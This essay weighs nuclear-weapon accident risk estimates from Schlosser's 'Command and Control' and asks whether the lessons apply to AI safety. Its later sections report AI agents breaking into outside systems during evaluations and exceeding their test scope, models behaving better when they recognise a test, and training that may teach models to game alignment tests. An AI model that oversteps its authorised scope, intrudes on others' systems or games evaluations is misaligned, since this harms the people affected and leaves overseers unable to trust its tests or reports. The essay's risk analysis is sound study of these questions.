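Discussions of the book often cite two other figures: a one-in-100,000 chance each year that a hydrogen bomb would explode by accident in the United States, and a one-in-125 chance for an atomic bomb. Both come from a 1955 Army study, *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*. Schlosser never obtained the study, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project built on it two years later and reproduced its numbers.

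To get these figures, the Army's analysts listed the major American disasters of the previous 50 years, such as earthquakes, floods and tornadoes, and worked out what size of nuclear explosion would have done similar damage. They did not examine any weapons. They reasoned that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. Their table of tolerable accidents per year allowed 0.00001 for weapons above ten megatons, 0.008 for those between one and ten kilotons and 0.05 for the smallest. The table's six limits add up to about 0.06 a year, or one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years.

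Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who studies the risk of nuclear war, got the 1957 document from Schlosser and reconstructed its method in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. He found that the limits roughly follow the area an explosion would destroy, so a weapon with a tenth of the yield is allowed to explode about 4.6 times as often. If the aim was to keep expected deaths equal to those from natural disasters, which he put at about 500 a year, then a limit of one in 100,000 implies that one large bomb would kill 50 million Americans. That was nearly a third of the population, and Hellman called the figure ridiculously high. The 1957 document does not explicitly state this aim, so his reconstruction may be partly responsible for the absurd figure. Either way, the limits are crude even as a statement of what the Army would tolerate.

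The limits proposed in 1957 don't measure how likely an explosion was. Schlosser correctly calls them "acceptable" probabilities, but Steven Shapin's review in the London Review of Books presents them as initial estimates of the danger and reports that later calculations put the chance of an accidental explosion over a decade at one in five for a hydrogen bomb and 100 per cent for an atomic bomb. The ten-year figures of this kind in the 1957 document show what would follow if every weapon were exactly as dangerous as the proposed limits allowed. Because the limit for the smallest weapons gave them practically no chance of getting through the decade safely, the document tightened it. Readers who take these numbers for measurements will think the Pentagon knew the risk and accepted it, when in fact nobody knew the risk.

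### Two readings of a near-miss

Since no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, most of the evidence comes from accidents in which some safeguards failed and others held. Goldsboro, the best-known example, can count either as a success for the design or as a narrow escape.

Which reading is more accurate depends on how likely the last safeguard was to fail in those conditions, and we can learn almost nothing about that from one success. By the same calculation as for the fires, a single trial without a failure is compatible with any failure rate up to 95 per cent.

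A near-miss is much more informative about the safeguards that failed than a record without an accidental explosion. If three safeguards each fail independently in one crash in 1,000, all three should fail together in one crash in a billion. When several fail in the same crash, the most likely explanation is that they were never independent. For example, an aircraft breaking up in mid-air can pull out pins and start timers at the same time.

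Claims of extreme safety usually rest on multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose a weapon has two switches, and each fails in one crash in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both switches fail in one crash in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each switch's failures have a common cause, such as a charred circuit board that lets current around both. Then both fail in about one crash in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Testing either switch alone would not reveal the difference, because each still fails in one crash in 1,000.

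Modern designers rely on the same multiplication. Wolfgang explains that they reach one in a million by placing two independent subsystems in series, each with a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000. Showing this for one subsystem takes about 3,000 clean trials instead of three million, but the combined figure holds only if the subsystems are independent. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), notes that links between components may be subtle and may appear only after severe damage from outside, which is when the safeguards have to work.

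Partial failures can also serve as warnings. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the example of Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. That month, debris burst a tyre on one flight, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Before July 2000, an analyst who looked only at crashes would have called Concorde the safest airliner in the world.

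Hellman acknowledges that he chose this example knowing how it ended. Many machines with worrying faults never crash. He also applies the method to nuclear war, where the steps are political crises and the probabilities are largely guesswork. The method suits weapon accidents better, because engineers can test what fire does to a switch. But it requires knowing how often accidents reached each step, and the surviving records are too incomplete for that.

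### Design or good fortune?

Shapin's review describes two critics who think the danger was never very great. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *Atomic Obsession* that fears of nuclear accidents are unjustified and that wars do not begin by accident, though he allowed that a sober effort to reduce the risk might be worthwhile. The historian Gerard DeGroot, writing about Schlosser's book in the *Daily Telegraph*, said that the system for preventing accidents "works". He added that one accidental explosion would be unlikely to end the world and that frightening books sell better than reassuring ones.

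DeGroot is probably right about the consequences. A four-megaton explosion in North Carolina would have been a catastrophe for the region, but it might not have led to war. Mueller's point about how wars begin applies to false alarms but has little bearing on whether a damaged bomb might go off.

The critics also have support from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had no reason to play down the danger because it was arguing for taking missiles off high alert. Its report *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that only one or two things went wrong in most past incidents, and that many of these incidents posed no serious risk in themselves. It infers from the lack of any accidental explosion that the probability of one is small, though not zero. But it warns that such failures are routine, and that each one leaves fewer safeguards in place if something else goes wrong at the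 same time.

Schlosser accepts that the record is impressive. The United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons, and he calculates that if one had detonated by accident or been stolen, the system would still have been 99.99857 per cent safe. But he argues that such a percentage is the wrong measure for the most dangerous technology ever invented, because a single failure could be a disaster. The percentage is also misleading because it gives a bomb that never left a bunker the same weight as one in a burning aircraft.

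Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), attributed the absence of a disaster less to "good design than good fortune". According to The Nation, Schlosser's book also concludes that the country was lucky.

People could be lucky in this way about all-out nuclear war without being able to tell. If such a war would have killed everyone who might later study the question, any historian who examines the record will find no such war in it, whether the risk was large or small. This survivorship bias makes the absence of all-out nuclear war weaker evidence of safety than it appears, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

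The bias hardly applies to one accidental detonation. Nearly all Americans would have survived an explosion at Goldsboro, and history books would record it. The absence of such an explosion from the record is therefore real evidence. The only exception would be an accident that started a war. In 1957, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project warned that commanders might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack and retaliate.

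How strong the evidence is depends on the length of the record. The most dangerous period ran from 1957, when sealed-pit weapons entered the arsenal, to 1991, when the bombers came off alert. If the risk for the whole stockpile had been the same in each of those 34 years, the chance of a clean record would have been as follows:

| Risk of an accidental detonation per year | Chance of none in 34 years |
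|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

The risk certainly varied over time, so these percentages are best read as averages. The clean record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 or 20 per cent a year. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between 0.1 per cent, which would mean that the weapons were fairly safe, and 2 per cent, which would mean that the country had only about an even chance of getting through the Cold War without an accidental detonation. If Sagan's "good fortune" means that a detonation was at least as likely as not, the average risk must have been 2 per cent a year or more. The clean record is compatible with a 2 per cent risk, but it is about twice as likely if the risk was 0.1 per cent.

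The absence of an explosion therefore limits how large the danger can have been, but it doesn't show whether the danger was negligible or high. Anyone who believes it was high has to argue from particular weapons and accidents, as Schlosser does with the switches at Goldsboro and the burned circuit boards at Sandia. Stevens, who spent much of his career on the problem, wrote in a history quoted by the National Security Archive that the public should accept that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

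## How do AI-safety writers use the book, and does its lesson carry over?

Luke Muehlhauser was among the first to treat *Command and Control* as evidence about AI. In 2013 he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Some months before the book came out, he asked online whether the world's political and business leaders would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine", and invited readers to suggest historical cases that might help answer it. He later posted long extracts from Schlosser's book below his question.

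Muehlhauser first listed reasons for concern, including leaders' mishandling of the 2008 financial crisis and the Iraq War. He then set out an argument for hope, crediting its structure to the researcher Carl Shulman. The argument was that AI will probably give visible warnings, leaders will probably respond with safety measures, and those measures will be enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He put the chance of no visible warning above 10 per cent, and he thought that leaders often fail to act even with plenty of warning.

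The extracts mainly concern that last doubt. They cover Walske's dispute over the one-in-a-million figure, Spray's tests on burned components, and lightning strikes on four Jupiter missiles in Italy. The lightning set off some of the missiles' batteries and released tritium into the cores of two warheads. The Air Force responded by putting up tall metal towers to draw the lightning away, rather than removing the warheads or fitting safety devices.

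Muehlhauser posted the passages with almost no commentary. They cannot have shaped his own answer, "probably not", because he had already given it in a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, before the book's release. A book about weapon accidents is also a skewed sample of how leaders behave, because it focuses on times when they ignored a warning.

### Roger's more mixed reading

Fabien Roger, an AI-safety researcher, listened to *Command and Control* together with Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), a classic on the strategy of nuclear threats. He found it frightening how many gambles governments took during the Cold War and how often hierarchies hid poor security. But he also saw the history as an example of serious effort. The United States spent billions on security, required two people for sensitive tasks and installed codes in hundreds of silos, even though these measures made the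 arsenal less efficient. Roger compares this to the trade-off between usefulness and safety in systems for keeping AI models under control. He judges that the nuclear measures came too slowly, often only after an incident, but still achieved more than current spending on securing AI.

He also credits individuals and publicity. Some safeguards might never have appeared if an engineer had not warned a superior in writing, which meant the superior would be blamed for an accident. Journalists and *Red Alert*, a novel about an unauthorised nuclear attack, also helped. This fits the SRAM case, in which a senator and a newspaper achieved more than years of briefings.

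Roger overstates the evidence when he claims that one-point safety and the strong link/weak link design probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions. This is plausible for one-point safety, since conventional explosives did go off in several crashes. But weapons with strong links entered the stockpile only in 1977, long after Goldsboro and most of the other well-documented near-misses.

He admits that if he had known everything he now knows about nuclear security, but not that 80 years had passed without a nuclear war, he would have been very pessimistic. The absence of nuclear war shows that a system can look brittle and still survive, but he doubts that this is much comfort about AI, which he describes as a new intelligent species.

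In an online debate over whether a technology's dangers discourage people from developing it, one participant recommended Schlosser's book for examples where they didn't. Competition can outweigh the danger, as it did when the armed services kept older weapons on alert.

### The argument in steps

Neither Muehlhauser nor Roger sets out the inference formally. A reconstruction, which is not theirs, would run as follows:

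1. People have operated a dangerous technology for years without a catastrophe.
2. Accidents and tests have shown that some safeguards were weaker than the people in charge believed.
3. The past cases are too few, or too unlike future ones, to put a low ceiling on the risk.
4. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the remaining safeguards will hold.

This modest conclusion does not imply that a catastrophe is likely, and Roger's admission is a warning against inferring that it is. For AI, the second premise is easy to support. The third is harder to judge, because some differences between AI and nuclear weapons support it and others weaken it.

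**AI systems change faster.** Iklé's complaint that new designs made the old record worthless applies more strongly to AI, because a bomb model stayed in the stockpile for years, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. An expert quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* said that nuclear weapons programmes evolve, but "it's not like the underlying capacity of the system itself evolves".

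Developers nevertheless rely on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger posed by the company's Claude models, argues that this experience makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The argument is reasonable for a model much like its predecessor but weakens with each jump in ability.

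**AI systems fail often and leave records**, so the evidence is far better than anything Sandia had. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that test was probably between about 10 and 36 per cent. Twenty-three fires without a nuclear explosion gave Stevens only an upper limit on the chance of one. Nine failures are enough to estimate a rate, and the testers can repeat the test after each attempted repair.

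Developers can also search their records on a scale that Sandia's engineers could not. In four other cases, Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four break-ins but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

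That huge number can mislead in the same way as Schlosser's 70,000 bombs. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, like a bomb that never left its bunker. A long period without trouble also doesn't prove that a safeguard is on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons.

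Companies also have to decide what a failure means, as the Air Force did at Damascus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Like the Air Force's focus on Powell's wrench, the misconfiguration explanation identifies what went wrong that day but leaves out why a small mistake could have such an effect.

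**An AI system may act on goals of its own.** Schlosser's subject is accidents, so his book is little affected by a frequent objection to nuclear comparisons, that governments build bombs to use them deliberately whereas AI-safety researchers mostly worry about accidents. The more serious difference is that a bomb does not respond to its safeguards. A circuit board that Spray charred in the laboratory behaved as it would have in a burning aircraft, but a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic also lists this among its report's limitations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught a model to game them.

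A fire or crash will almost never, by chance, produce the pattern of pulses that unlocks the strong link switch. But an AI agent trying to complete a task can search for the equivalent of that pattern, or for a way around the switch.

Anthropic's case for low risk combines several claims, including that the models lack strong covert abilities, that tests would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm. These safeguards may not be independent, because a model with greater covert abilities than its developers believe could undermine all three claims at once, much as one charred circuit board could carry current around two switches.

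### What nuclear safety practice can supply

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in general. Critics of the analogy say AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, and depends heavily on private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that even a loose comparison can provide concepts, serve as a warning against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

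Much of the literature she reviews concerns arms races, treaties and international control, so its conclusions resemble Schlosser's but rest on different evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, studied the failed attempts to place atomic energy under international control after 1945. They concluded that secrecy can damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Schlosser found something similar inside one government, where Sandia's engineers could not see the accident records.

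Stafford and colleagues, another team in Hatz's review, modelled technology races and found that investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Schlosser gives a nuclear example, a study called Project Crescent, in which Sandia tried to design a "supersafe" bomb that would neither detonate nor scatter plutonium if it fell from 40,000 feet. The Air Force was unenthusiastic until it saw that such a bomb might let it resume flying armed bombers on airborne alert. Nobody built the bomb, which would have been three or four times as heavy as most hydrogen bombs.

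Another lesson from nuclear practice is to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that the risk from a nuclear power plant should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no such threshold exists for AI, and that companies and AI-safety organisations have used their own judgements instead.

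They are right that the people who build a system should not be the only ones to decide how safe it must be. But they also say that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation, even for nuclear systems during the Cold War. In Schlosser's history of the weapons, Army analysts chose the 1955 limits without asking the public, and Walske set the 1968 standards in a memo, so Starr's principle fits nuclear power much better than the arsenal.

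A threshold is also useful only if engineers can tell whether a system meets it. Walske's standard concerned a definite event, a nuclear detonation, in conditions Sandia could reproduce, such as a fire. Cotra writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that more capable AI will work against human control. A one-in-a-million limit on that outcome would be even harder to apply than the Pentagon's original figure.

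### Safe because of its limits

Anthropic's risk assessment is a current example of this argument. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, the review questioned Anthropic's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's argument starts from the models' limited ability, and its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

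Early nuclear bombs were safe because crews kept the core separate, so accidents with them revealed little about sealed-pit weapons. Likewise, if a model does no serious harm because it is not capable enough, its good record is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Anthropic does not make this comparison with nuclear weapons.

A bomb crew knew whether the core was in place, but nobody can inspect a model's capabilities so directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

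Access to the evidence matters here as it did at Sandia. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. The company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms for future ones. For the later review, METR also saw extensive non-public data.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this break-in happened, the danger does not have to be inferred from a clean record. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records that the incident led to a Senate subcommittee hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", at which METR's president testified.

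In Schlosser's terms, this incident was closer to a Broken Arrow than to a near-miss, because the agents broke into a real organisation's systems. It does not contradict METR's judgement about Anthropic's models, because that judgement concerned catastrophic harm.
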